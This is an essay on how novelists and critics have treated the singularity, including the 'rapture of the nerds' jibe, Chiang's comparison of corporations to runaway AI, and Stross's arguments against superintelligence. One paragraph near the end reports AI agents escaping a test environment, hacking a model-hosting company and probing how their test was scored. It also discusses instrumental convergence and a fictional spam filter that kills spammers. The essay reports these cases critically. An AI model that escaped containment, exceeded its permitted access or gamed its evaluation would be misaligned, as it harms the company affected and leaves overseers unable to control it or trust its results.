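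Another commenter, Steven Francis Murphy, complained that singularity fiction assumes everyone will want uploading and be able to afford it. He expected a new division between haves and have-nots. An anonymous reader's reply illustrates Doctorow's point well. The reader assured Murphy that "Nobody will be left behind" and said that, if still a distinct entity after the singularity, he or she would scoop up all the have-nots, place them in a billion simulated lives and find out which they preferred.

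Three years later the journalist Annalee Newitz attacked the promise itself in io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*. Newitz had met a believer who expected eating potato chips after the singularity to bring sublime ecstasy, because people could concentrate completely on the chip. Newitz called this vision of the future a failure of imagination, because it only makes the present more intense. It is close to Lindsey's heaven, where the saved can eat what they like.

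In the essay, Newitz drew an alternative from history. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, and then bacteria evolved resistance to it. Machines were supposed to lift the burden of labour from the poor, but when Friedrich Engels walked through industrial Manchester, he found lives ruined by pollution and factory cities. Newitz concluded that powerful technologies solve some problems and then cause others that nobody anticipated.

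Newitz exaggerated in writing that penicillin left people "just as vulnerable to disease" in the long run, since antibiotics still save enormous numbers of lives. The Manchester example is stronger, though Newitz grants that industry also improved many lives. But the argument is against a perfect future, and it doesn't make rapid and overwhelming change any less likely. Vinge, who expected the human era to end, would have agreed that unforeseen problems were coming.

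In Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven* (2010), Doctorow agreed with Newitz about people who treat the singularity as a scientific prediction or a social project, but thought Newitz was wrong about the novels. Vinge's *Rainbows End*, Rudy Rucker's *Postsingular* and others are about problems hidden inside solutions. Doctorow said that fiction uses the singularity as a straw man to criticise the belief that technology cures everything. His own example was the record industry, which foresaw that people would have disc readers in every room and would buy their music again on CD, but not that the same machines would let them copy the discs and share the music online.

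### The joke as a novel

Doctorow and Stross had by then written two comic novellas on these lines, which became *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) with the addition of a third part. A billion people remain on Earth, and the rest have uploaded themselves into a cloud of computers made from dismantled moons and planets. Huw Jones, a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have joined the cloud, sits on a jury that decides whether inventions from the cloud are safe to release. In Libya he catches a virus that turns him into a communication device for an alien ambassador, partly because speaking Welsh has given his throat the right exercise. He travels through America, part of which is now the Sovereign Christian States. He ends up in the cloud, testifying before a galactic tribunal that may eliminate everyone who still has a body.

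The plot makes believers and refusers look equally silly. Huw's pottery and bicycle do not protect him, and his enemies on Earth include Christians who have been thinking about their own apocalypse for much longer than the nerds have. Pawel Frelik, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, found the book extremely funny but said it had little else to offer. He compared its effect to that of the *Transformers* films and suspected that the thin plot and characters were deliberate. Once people can adjust their personalities with sliders, as the uploaded Huw can, there may be little room for drama.

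The title sounds more contemptuous than Doctorow and Stross were. Doctorow called the book a work of "measured ambivalence" and said parts of the singularity story excited him as much as they excited its keenest promoters. Stross wrote that it would be "kind of cool" if everyone uploaded to AI heaven tomorrow. He described himself as a sceptic and "not a hater", but wouldn't call himself an optimist either.

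### Whether the resemblance matters

A prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. If astronomers found a comet on course for Earth and there were a few places on a rocket, their announcement would include an imminent end and a small number of the saved, but it would still be worth checking the comet's orbit. Danaylov (2012), in *Cory Doctorow on AI*, noted Doctorow's "militant atheism" alongside his description of the singularity as a progressive apocalypse. The likeness to religion is at most a reason to look harder at the evidence, though an atheist would naturally count it against the idea.

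Sullivan complained that people quote the line about the Rapture from MacLeod's novel and forget that the story proves the nerds "*right*". The Outwarders did manage to upload themselves, the results had inner lives, and the character who makes the joke has to change her mind. A novel proves nothing about real uploading, but this one does show that MacLeod was objecting to what the nerds wanted. His joke does not require them to be wrong about what they could build.

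Sullivan also thought that the joke fits only one version of the singularity, which he called the "Technorapture". In it, something grows exponentially for a few hours, everybody on Earth uploads, and perhaps they vanish. He found it perfectly reasonable to reject this version, and noted that the vanishing in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* was a plot device. But he did not think that rejecting it disposed of the underlying idea that people will learn to raise intelligence as they have learned to change other things. Uploading has a close counterpart in Lindsey, but recursive self-improvement has no obvious one.

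The best test is to compare the reasons. Lindsey's date depends on reading a remark of Jesus in the Gospel of Matthew as a reference to 1948. Krieger, Forste and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, reported that the most common guess for the singularity was about 2035, and gave an argument that anybody can follow:

- A brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with 1,000 connections that can fire 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second.
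- In 1998, a hundred good personal computers cost about as much as hiring one engineer, and together they handled about 2 × 10¹² bits a second.
- The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of about 50,000.
- If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, sixteen doublings cover that gap in 32 years, or by about 2030.

The calculation estimates how much raw signalling a brain could do. Its weak step is the assumption that matching this amount is what matters, because a fast enough computer with no suitable program would not think at all. An opponent can also dispute the number of connections or check whether prices really keep halving. This sort of argument can contain ordinary errors of fact or reasoning, and people can discover them well before 2035.

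Other parts of the same document are closer to faith. It recommends cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. A small table shows that you live if you sign up and it works, and are dead in every other case. The editor of the web page that reproduces the document compared this with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God risks little and might gain everything. Because the table leaves out the price and the odds, the same reasoning would justify paying for almost any offer of eternal life.

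Scholars of religion usually leave aside whether such beliefs are true. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) argued that Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec took over the themes of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, though nearly all such modern authors reject the God who goes with them. In the ancient versions, people alienated from a corrupt world receive purified bodies and enter a new kingdom. In the modern ones, the slow and mortal body is the corruption, and cyberspace is the kingdom. Kurzweil made the comparison easy by describing his work as a "spiritual quest".

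Geraci supported this by drawing a contrast with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist tradition allows natural and manufactured objects to share in the sacred. Priests there performed rituals to introduce robots to factories, and popular books on robotics put much less emphasis on escaping the body. This is decent evidence that religious background shapes people's hopes for machines. It is not evidence about what machines will be able to do, and Geraci did not claim that it was.

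Believers have mostly resisted the comparison with religion. Krüger notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early campaigner for the singularity, demanded in 1999 that it be sharply separated from religious ideas, in a document where he also looked forward to making people into gods. Yudkowsky did insist that everyone should share in this, so there would be no chosen few. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky and Naam debated the matter after a magazine article dismissed the singularity as a faith-based initiative inspired by science fiction. Dvorsky objected that technology really might escape human understanding and control. This is the right kind of reply because it addresses what could happen rather than the character of the people who expect it.

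### Whether the mockery spreads the belief

Geraci also criticized the novelists. He knew that Stross and Doctorow were not simply enthusiasts. *Accelerando* has selfish machines that use uploaded minds as money, and Doctorow's 2003 novel centers on a murder over plans to replace the animated figures of a Disney park with virtual reality. But Geraci argued that such books "help spread Apocalyptic AI by making its promises familiar and comfortable for their readers". Readers who see enough characters restore themselves from backup stop asking whether this is possible.

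He offered no evidence from readers, only the growing presence of these ideas in popular culture, which Kurzweil's publicity could explain equally well. Still, the claim is plausible. Some readers have taken *Accelerando* as a story of transcendence despite its ending, and a joke about upload heaven requires an audience that knows what upload heaven is. MacLeod's novel had a different effect on Hanson, who already believed in the technology and came away thinking about how Extropians looked to everyone else.

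Stross now writes about belief in the singularity. He told AFP that the cluster of movements running from transhumanism to longtermism is what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He called the cluster TESCREAL, an acronym from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres. At the time, he was working on a story in which no singularity has happened but everybody believes in one, and humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built.

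## The view that companies and states will shape the change

Vernor Vinge also tried to imagine a future without a singularity. In February 2007 he gave a talk about it for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages people to think thousands of years ahead. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, still called the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, and wrote that events after it are as unimaginable to people now as opera is to a flatworm. But he thought a good science fiction writer should always consider other outcomes. If people are still in charge in a century, plans for more than fifty years ahead could matter a great deal.

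Other writers think that companies and governments deserve attention rather than a single superhuman machine, even if machines become very capable. They expect the future to arrive unevenly, through existing institutions. Their motto is the novelist William Gibson's often-quoted remark that the future is already here but not very evenly distributed.

### Futures without a singularity

As in 1998, Vinge thought the singularity might fail because of software. In his scenario, hardware improves for a while, but ever larger software projects fail, and companies abandon them no matter how much they have spent. Full automation turns out to be dangerous. Human flight controllers occasionally send two aircraft into each other, but a bug in an automatic system could send a dozen to the same point. Customers lose interest in faster chips that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's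 Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, then ends for lack of demand, perhaps long before chips reach a physical limit. Vinge called these years the Age of Failed Dreams, and in his scenario the singularity still has not happened by 2040.

Vinge (2005) had described a similar levelling off two years earlier in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he expected programmers in such a world to choose between digging through old software and rewriting what already existed. His novel *A Deepness in the Sky* is set thousands of years after such a levelling off.

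In his 2007 talk, Vinge described three futures for people who survive the Age of Failed Dreams. In "A Return to MADness", the great powers go back to mutual assured destruction, in which each side deters the other with enough nuclear weapons to destroy it, and environmental trouble makes war more likely. Vinge thought people had forgotten how dangerous the years from 1970 to 1990 were, when tens of thousands of warheads could have gone off within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. He could think of no other threat "where our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction". In "The Golden Age", the population shrinks peacefully and everyone lives well. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly set civilisation back, and it recovers. He found the Wheel much more plausible than the Golden Age, and wanted self-sufficient settlements in space as insurance.

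The software failure looks much less likely now than it did in 2007. Jordan Schneider opened ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom*, a 2026 conversation with the novelist, by saying "We're living in the age of Claude Code", referring to Anthropic's programming agent. But Vinge's later futures don't depend on that failure, because a nuclear war could destroy a civilisation with clever machines as easily as one without them.

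The novelist Bruce Sterling had been less respectful when he spoke to the same foundation in June 2004. He called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the talk, he said that computer networks had grown wildly while water networks had not, and that the world was running short of water. He also complained that the singularity had no business model, an objection that is weaker now that companies sell AI systems. His complaint about the word "intelligence" holds up better, because he said that people who fail to define their terms can easily divide by zero and reach infinite speed.

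Sterling looked for earlier events that resembled a singularity and found the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb was sudden and seemed to open a new era, but it ended up as another tool and another problem. He expected any real singularity to be messy in the same way, with several happening on different schedules. The people living after them would find most things banal.

Sterling also asked how a society could slow a dangerous technology down. It could award a "Relinquishment Nobel" for restraint, or let commerce ruin the prestige of the scientists involved. If the technology had already levelled a few cities, a world government could monitor and imprison everyone who worked on it. A commenter on MetaFilter's *One for the Copper Tops* (2004) took Sterling's main point to be that a singularity can happen only if a lot of people and institutions let it. Vinge had argued that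 refusing to develop a technology would only hand the advantage to someone else. Sterling's list doesn't really answer him, because its most forceful method would be used only after the technology had destroyed cities.

In the same year the novelist Geoff Ryman and his students at Clarion West, a workshop for science fiction writers, published the Mundane Manifesto, which promised a collection of stories with no interstellar travel, aliens or alternative universes. The manifesto does not mention the singularity. According to quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Geoff Ryman*, the subjects it leaves open include robotics, virtual realities and nanotechnology. A later, shorter version for writers submitting to the British magazine *Interzone* seems to have been stricter. A reader who commented on the novelist Rudy Rucker's essay *On Mundane SF* (2007) understood this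 version to exclude conscious robots and the copying of minds into artificial brains.

Ryman told the magazine Locus, in *Geoff Ryman* (2011), that mundane science fiction is about "total social change". He was disappointed that television writers ignored their scientific advisers, whose advice would have forced them to reimagine the whole social background. Julian Todd, who defended the manifesto in the comments on Rucker's essay, compared science fiction to a museum in Bangkok where every statue showed the Buddha in one of three postures. He thought most of the genre was about escape, whether by breaking physical laws, being rescued by aliens or moving into cyberspace. He wanted stories in which big things happen and "there is no lifeboat".

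Rucker called this the most cogent defence he had seen, but he preferred to write escape literature. His best objection was that a Mundane writer in the year 1000 would have allowed stories only about alchemy, the plague and the papacy. The objection also applies to anyone who expects present institutions to shape the future, because reasoning from those institutions cannot foresee a change that replaces them.

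### The jackpot

Gibson's novel *The Peripheral* (2014) imagines enormous change that most people have no way to escape. Flynne Fisher lives in a poor American country town in the near future, where the reliable sources of money are a chain store and the illegal drug trade. While filling in for her brother at what she thinks is a job testing a video game, she sees a murder. The game is actually London about seventy years later. Rich Londoners communicate with the past as a hobby, through a server that nobody understands. Each contact splits off a separate history, so nothing they do in the past can change their own.

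Wilf Netherton, a publicist in London, tells Flynne about the disaster between her time and his, which people call the jackpot. It killed about four fifths of humanity over some forty years. The climate changed, droughts came, crops failed, bees and other important species died out, antibiotics stopped working, and there were several epidemics, none catastrophic on its own. There was no comet and nothing that really counted as a nuclear war. The jackpot had no clear beginning. People caused it and continued to do so after they knew.

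Clean energy, new drugs and nanotechnology all arrived during the jackpot, in time to help the people who could pay for them. Netherton's London is comfortable, quiet and nearly empty, and its rulers include the descendants of Russian oligarchs. A graph of its technology would look much like the ones that believers in the singularity draw, but the people who survived to benefit from that technology were mostly rich.

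Money and institutions also matter to the plot. The Londoners set up a company in Flynne's world, make a fortune on the markets with better trading software than anyone there has, and spend it on guards and influence. The murderer's side does the same. Neither side needs a superintelligence to take over most of what matters in her county, because seventy years of ordinary progress in software and a willingness to spend are enough.

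As a forecast, the jackpot depends on luck, because the disasters must kill most people but leave the laboratories working. Vinge's Wheel of Time seems more likely, since a collapse that empties cities would probably also close the factories that make chips. Still, Gibson shows that a writer can describe the end of the familiar world in terms a reader recognises, without treating the future as unknowable, by having it happen slowly and for many reasons.

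### Corporations as old, slow machines

Charles Stross used to have a recipe for fiction set ten years ahead. About 90 percent of that future was already here, because buildings, cars and people last, another 9 percent was predictable from industry plans, and 1 percent was a surprise. By 2017 he thought the proportions were nearer 80, 15 and 5. He tried to explain why in *Dude, you broke the future!* (2018), the text of a talk he gave in December 2017 to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. He ruled out the singularity, because he saw little sign of humanlike, self-directed machines. Following Ken MacLeod's advice that history is science fiction's secret weapon, he looked to the past and argued that corporations are a form of artificial intelligence, which therefore dates from some time between 1553 and 1844.

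On this view, a corporation is an artificial entity that pursues goals and that the law treats as a person. It can replace its employees one at a time, much as a body replaces its cells, and even a chief executive must be replaced if he does it enough damage. Whatever a company makes, it must also bring in money, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will take it over.

Stross compared this with instrumental convergence, the idea in AI safety that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and surviving. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which eventually turns the solar system into them. Stross said that revenue is to corporations what paperclips are to this AI. In his view, Elon Musk feared such a machine but already ran several, including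 Tesla, which Stross described as a battery maximizer.

Stross's best example is the car. Manufacturers, oil companies, road builders and insurers each look after their own business, but together they have reshaped cities, encouraged wars over oil and helped cause roughly one and a quarter million road deaths a year. The serious point of the comparison is that a large organisation, or several together, can steadily produce a result that nobody in it wants.

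But the history of cars also shows that people can push back. Turn signals and four-wheel brakes were optional in the 1930s, and cars in the 1970s lacked crumple zones, until laws changed that. Stross thought this kind of control was breaking down because regulators often come from the industry they regulate and keep serving it, and because they act too late. The European rule requiring websites to warn people about cookies, small files that track visitors, arrived in 2011 but would have been useful in about 1995. Tim Berners-Lee estimated that the web went through five years of change in every calendar year, which would put the rule about eighty years behind.

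One of Stross's own figures weakens the picture of companies as unstoppable. A typical large American company lasted sixty years in the 1950s but under twenty by 2017, so most now last less than a human working life. The market that selects them persists, but it has no management to appeal to.

### Fears about machines and fears about capitalism

Ted Chiang had published much the same comparison that month. When a reader asked who had copied whom, Stross replied that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk and had been writing about the idea since 2010. In Boing Boing (2017), Cory Doctorow counted himself a third believer in "slow AIs".

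Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, used the comparison to dismiss the fear of a destructive superintelligent AI. He began with Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and redesigns itself until it destroys civilisation to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI did what every technology startup wished it could do, which was to grow exponentially and eliminate its competitors. He had once found it odd that such a machine could solve problems beyond any human but lacked what psychologists call insight, the ability to step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations were already machines without insight. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. He concluded that the billionaires' fears were sincere but revealed only what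 the billionaires were like, because they had imagined an evil that resembled themselves.

He extended the point in a 2021 interview with Ezra Klein, quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*. He said most fears of technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us", and asked how frightened people would be of a new technology in a country run like Denmark. The argument works well for unemployment, which matters less to people who keep their health care and income, but less well for the strawberry-picking AI, which would be just as dangerous in Denmark.

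In the 2023 essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", Chiang compared AI to the management consultants whom executives hire partly to take the blame for layoffs. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books, Crockett (2025) asked him about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Chiang doubted that it was a new problem. He said he would not want the oil company ExxonMobil to have an AI that was better than humans at getting things done and always obeyed, and that no company would buy one that did what was best for the world whatever its owner said.

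By July 2026, Chiang thought science fiction's old questions no longer applied. In Gamereactor's *The science, the fiction, the thought*, an interview at a Spanish literary festival, he said that the question used to be whether people should hand their decisions to a machine, and that there were good arguments on both sides. Now it was "Should you turn your decision-making over to Amazon?", and he saw no good argument for that. He called generative AI "a tool of corporate power" and said that companies used talk of thinking machines as a smokescreen.

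In October Chiang discussed what this means for novelists with the writer Charlie Jane Anders. Anders (2026), in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, worried that any story about a machine with feelings now helps to sell chatbots. Readers kept asking how her fictional AIs commented on ChatGPT, although they weren't about ChatGPT. Chiang suggested stories in which language models are no good, or in which an AI proposes solutions to climate change and all of them are terrible. A writer who wants a machine with real feelings could set the story in the distant future or an alternative past, or explain the science carefully enough that nobody mistakes the machine for a language model. He admitted that none of these approaches was safe from misreading, and said that nobody could write anything so plain that Musk would understand it as intended.

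Stross had made a related complaint in a 2023 talk called "We're Sorry We Created the Torment Nexus". The title refers to a joke about a company that proudly builds the terrible invention from a novel warning people not to build it. He said that science fiction writers are entertainers who work for money, and that billionaires who loved their books as boys were now spending fortunes to make the plots real. The historian Jill Lepore holds a similar view. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, an October 2026 interview with Hedges about her book, she traces the ideas of Silicon Valley's leaders to science fiction, comic books and the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century. She thinks they want to replace liberal democracy with automated systems, so companies might capture the state as well.

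### What ownership leaves open

The quickest reply to Chiang was *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander agreed that corporations resemble dangerous AIs, because both are non-human optimizers, meaning processes that push relentlessly towards one goal. Evolution is another. He saw no reason why this resemblance should make such AIs less likely. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes that since stars are the real fusion plants, engineers will never build one.

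Alexander also disliked Chiang's psychology. He compared it to an amateur therapist who hears a patient say that her husband hates their children and decides that she secretly hates them herself, when in fact the husband is abusing them. He traced the fear to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, not to billionaires. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whose review praised MacLeod's novel, call it a scandal that Vinge's 1990s dream still shapes debate about AI. It may be, but the same reply applies, because an idea's origin in a novel does not settle whether it is true.

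Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One said Chiang was using AI to write about capitalism, and suggested worrying about both. Another thought the two dangers were connected, because the organisations most likely to build a runaway machine are companies that put money first. That seems right, though Chiang went further than these readers allowed, writing that the doomsayers' fears did not reflect a real threat.

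His reason was that a truly intelligent machine would have insight, but his own example undermines it. A corporation can employ thousands of people who see that it is doing harm and still go on doing it. If an organisation can have that insight without acting on it, a machine could also understand that people do not want the Earth covered in strawberries and carry on planting them. Alexander made the same point about Facebook, which in a sense "knows" that people value their offline friendships, because its staff know it, but has no incentive to use the knowledge.

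Chiang's ExxonMobil argument is stronger because it does not depend on AI being weak. In 2025 he also said that language models would probably not become reliable or capable of actual reasoning. That forecast has held up badly, since models in late 2026 can reason through long problems and write working software. But his political conclusion still holds, because an oil company with a capable, obedient machine is more worrying than one with an incapable machine.

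His two imaginary machines leave out a third kind, which serves neither its owner nor the world. The OpenAI models that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, are an example. Chris Hedges, introducing Lepore, said that these agents, more than a thousand of them, had developed their own goals. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, gives a more specific account, in which the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This looks rather like Stross's account of companies, with scores in place of revenue. The agents do not look like a tool of corporate power, since the hack caused OpenAI trouble and brought it no benefit. OpenAI's priorities still matter, because it built the agents and ran the test, but better priorities would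 not have told its engineers how to keep the agents inside the test environment.

### Where the comparison breaks

The largest difference between corporations and AIs is speed. A corporation acts about as fast as its meetings allow, so governments have some chance of catching up. Stross pointed out that European judges took until 2017 to decide that Uber, founded in 2009, was a taxi company, a delay that hurt taxi drivers but was not a catastrophe. He conceded that law would do even worse against "true AIs", which evolve too fast for it. The history of companies would offer no guide to a hard takeoff, but in a soft one, companies and governments would decide much of what happened along the way.

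The novelist and historian Ada Palmer expects slower change than Silicon Valley does. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row*, a 2026 conversation (Liu, Palmer and Erkers), she said that people in technology ask her whether they are so special that they have had six revolutions like Gutenberg's, ten years apart. She tells them there has been only one, the computer. Personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and generative AI are all stages of it, just as the printing press kept having new effects for decades, through pamphlets and then newspapers.

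This is a useful correction for anyone who overlooks the history before ChatGPT, but it doesn't tell us much about speed. The singularity story adds recursive self-improvement, in which a machine helps to design a better version of itself, something a printing press never did. Chiang doubts recursive self-improvement, and told Billy Perrigo of *Time* that it was "jarring" to hear people discuss it as a real prospect.

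Palmer and Liu were more persuasive about the language of inevitability. Liu compared it to Venice's theft of the body of St Mark from Alexandria, which was meant to prove that Venice was a great Christian city. People making a frightening change like to present themselves as agents of history, because then nobody can blame them. Palmer added that this helps them accept what they are doing.

Software is also easier to copy than a company's staff. A company that needs a second excellent engineer has to find, recruit and train one, and a company that doubles its staff usually becomes slower and more confused. Copying a program takes only more hardware. Each copy is as good as the original and has the same faults, so one fault can appear in a thousand places on the same afternoon, whereas car companies took most of a century to spread their effects around the world.

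The most important difference is the staff. Chiang admitted in 2017 that corporations "don't operate autonomously". Employees limit a company's ideas to those that fit in some person's head. They also limit what it can do, because they can refuse, resign, leak documents or strike. Chiang told Crockett that most people who work for large corporations are to some degree unhappy with the effect those corporations have on the world. They usually do the work anyway, so their restraint on companies is weak, but it sometimes works. *Technological Futures* (Chiang and Kurant, 2024) discussed the Hollywood strikes, after which writers and actors won significant restrictions on the use of generative AI. Chiang thought capitalism was looking for the perfect worker in AI, but would need human workers for the foreseeable future.

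Stross had already imagined companies run by software in *Accelerando*. In the 2017 talk he noted that real corporations relied entirely on humans for their first century and a half and were now automating quickly. Automation makes them more like the machine that Chiang said was only a reflection of them.

Liu thinks the preparation began long before AI, with what he calls the gradual mechanization of humans. Forty years ago, he said, customer service workers were respected professionals. Companies then gave them scripts and stopped letting them use their judgement, until the job consisted of reading out the right answer. After that, a company can easily replace the person with a language model, and the customer may hardly notice, though the company loses someone who could have departed from the script.

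## Stross's argument that people want servants, not machines with wills

Charles Stross expected machines to become something close to a worker who may only read out the right answer. In June 2011 he published "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", and his short version of the case was "Santa Claus doesn't exist." He wrote the essay to correct readers of *Accelerando* who kept emailing him in the belief that he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot".

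The essay drew attention quickly. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted it on 22 June, and Discover described a "nerd echo chamber" reverberating with the debate. Stross's authorship mattered because, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stross, Charles*, Vinge's singularity had shaped his career more than any other influence.

In the long version, which CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reprints with early comments, Stross first concedes that he could not prove a human-equivalent AI would never rapidly turn itself into something like a god. He would have had to prove that a complicated thing nobody had really tried was impossible. He could only guess at the odds, which he thought were poor.

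### The argument step by step

On AI, his reasoning comes to this:

1. Machines would reach superintelligence by increments, and on the way somebody would have to build a human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of the human body. It lasted because it helped primates survive, and a machine has little use for what helps a primate survive.
3. People who pay for a machine want useful work from it. They will leave out the need for sleep, the laziness, the unstable moods and any motives of its own.
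4. Conscious software might deserve rights, and the legal and ethical trouble would put builders off.
5. Few people will therefore build a human-equivalent AI, so superintelligence is unlikely.

Stross used jokes to argue that buyers want servants rather than machines with wills. He did not want a self-driving car that argued about where to go or a robot housekeeper that spent all its time watching sport on television, and he certainly did not want an abandoned software project to sue him for maintenance.

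Stross asked whether it would be murder to shut down a program that is in some sense conscious. Programmers can breed software by making many variants, keeping the best and deleting the rest, so he also asked whether breeding programs towards consciousness would be genocide. Governments tightly regulate destructive research on human embryos, and Stross thought societies might restrict experiments on borderline minds too, for fear that they would lead to inhumane uses of people.

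Stross expected neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one, "or any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst". This went further than Max More, who in 1998 had doubted a sudden leap but still forecast a surge. Stross expected machines to get steadily better at noticing what people need and supplying it, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". He saw a risk of disaster only in people's own self-destructive impulses.

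That is much more confident than his opening concession. In the comments, he wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", but was deathly tired of fans who demanded to know how many femtoseconds remained until they could upload. The most defensible version of his view is the practical advice near the end, that it is unwise to live as if any of this will arrive within one's lifetime.

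The essay gives less space to its other two targets, mind uploading and the simulation argument. Stross thought uploading might be possible, but expected a religious war over it first, because a mind that runs as software seems to refute the idea of an immortal soul. He also thought the body would be harder to copy than the mind, and that uploaded people would keep returning to the real world or to a simulation just like it. The simulation argument is Nick Bostrom's case that people may already be living in a computer simulation run by an advanced civilisation. Stross doubted that anyone able to run one would bother simulating such primitive ancestors, and pointed out that nobody inside could test the idea.

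### What readers objected to

One commenter, Simon, distrusted any argument that depends on nobody wanting to build something, especially when the thing "sounds really cool". He said he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could, regardless of the consequences. He thought somebody would eventually build one if it was possible.

In 2011 Stross could still have answered that half a dozen enthusiasts can't do much without money and that investors would not pay. That answer no longer holds, because investors are now paying for general ability. An August 2026 essay by Alberto Romero, quoted on oook.info, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as betting on coding agents that can program better AI systems. These are some of the most valuable companies in the field, and they could pursue this goal without wanting a machine that is lazy or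 moody.

Another reader wrote that Stross had asked only whether a self-improving AI was possible "based on a human template", not whether one was possible at all. The reader suspected that self-improvement was much harder than it sounds, perhaps impossible, for a program that has no model to work from and must avoid breaking itself. Stross agreed with this second point and added that the brain may be so optimised as "the operating system for a shaved plains ape" that nobody could easily adjust a copy of it.

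But his reply is still about copies of brains, and it uses "human-equivalent" in two senses. When Stross says that human-equivalent AI must come before superintelligence, the phrase has to mean a machine as *capable* as a person, but when he says that nobody wants one, it means a machine that is *like* a person, with moods and private plans. Buyers can refuse the second and still pay well for the first. The AI systems of 2026 hold conversations and write working software without needing sleep, so a machine can have such abilities without being like a person.

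The economist Robin Hanson, who doubted runaway self-improvement for other reasons, made a similar complaint in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*. He called Stross's essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". Most thoughtful believers in the singularity, he wrote, would agree that designers of AI would try to make it solicitous and free of human failings. Such machines could still transform everything in a decade, because designing them that way doesn't settle when they will appear, how fast they will improve, whether the growth will happen in one place, or what it will do to the world economy.

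One commenter gave Stross better support by raising the old notion of an "AI-complete" problem, one that no machine could solve without being a full mind. If understanding speech or driving a car required consciousness and a will, buyers who wanted those abilities would get the consciousness and will too, whether they liked it or not. The commenter thought this increasingly unlikely, since computers had already managed half the problems usually listed as AI-complete with "no consciousness required". Computers have since managed the rest, and nothing about the result requires us to call them conscious. Stross's argument has held up well on this point. Nobody in the discussion asked whether training a machine could also give it something resembling a will.

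### A machine whose self is somebody else

Stross did see one way to have a conscious machine without the trouble, which he credited to the Canadian novelist Karl Schroeder. On this account, consciousness is a mechanism for keeping track of what goes on inside a body. It normally applies to the person's own body, but after a brain tumour or injury, some people locate their identity in an external object. Others are convinced that they are dead, even though they know that their body is alive and walking about.

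If an injury can change what a mind regards as its self, a designer might be able to choose what a machine regards as its self. The machine could then be made to identify with its user, perceiving the user's needs as its own and having no competing needs. Stross allowed that such a machine might endanger its human by accident, but thought it no more likely to turn on them deliberately than a person is to shoot themselves in the head. He also thought it no more likely to make itself smarter for its own purposes than a hand is to grow a motorcycle and ride off.

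The comparison with the hand is weak because a hand, unlike its owner, cannot plan or acquire better tools. A machine that took its user's needs as its own would have the user's reasons for wanting a more capable helper, and improving itself might be the easiest way to get one.

Schroeder's idea also conflicts with the rest of Stross's essay. Stross had counted the ethics of conscious software among the "huge show-stoppers". If a displaced self solves that problem, he loses one of his reasons for expecting few conscious machines. But it may not solve it, because many people would be more disturbed by a conscious being built so that it cannot want anything for itself than by a robot housekeeper that resents its work.

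Stross used the idea in his novel *Rule 34* (2011), a police story set in near-future Edinburgh. Detective Inspector Liz Kavanaugh runs a small unit that watches internet fads for signs of new kinds of crime. Spammers begin to die in grotesque accidents at home. The killer turns out to be ATHENA, a program that grew out of research on spam filtering and has found that killing spammers is an effective way to stop spam.

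This is consistent with Stross's reassurance, which was only that the machine would not turn on the human it identifies with. White blood cells kill bacteria because they serve the body, and a filter that takes the interests of everyone with an inbox as its own would likewise treat spammers as an infection. The more completely it adopts its users' needs, the less weight it gives anyone else, unless somebody has also taught it to care about outsiders.

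*Rule 34* poses an even bigger problem for the claim that disaster would need self-destructive impulses. Its characters want less junk mail, which is about as harmless a wish as people have, and a servant with no ambitions commits murder on their behalf.

### Intelligence with nobody at home

The Canadian novelist and biologist Peter Watts fiercely opposes the idea that a mind without a self would be a mere tool. One of the first commenters on Stross's essay was reminded of Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006), in which intelligence without sentience is the stronger kind. The book is named after a real condition in which people with damage to the brain's visual cortex insist that they see nothing, yet point to objects in front of them far more accurately than chance.

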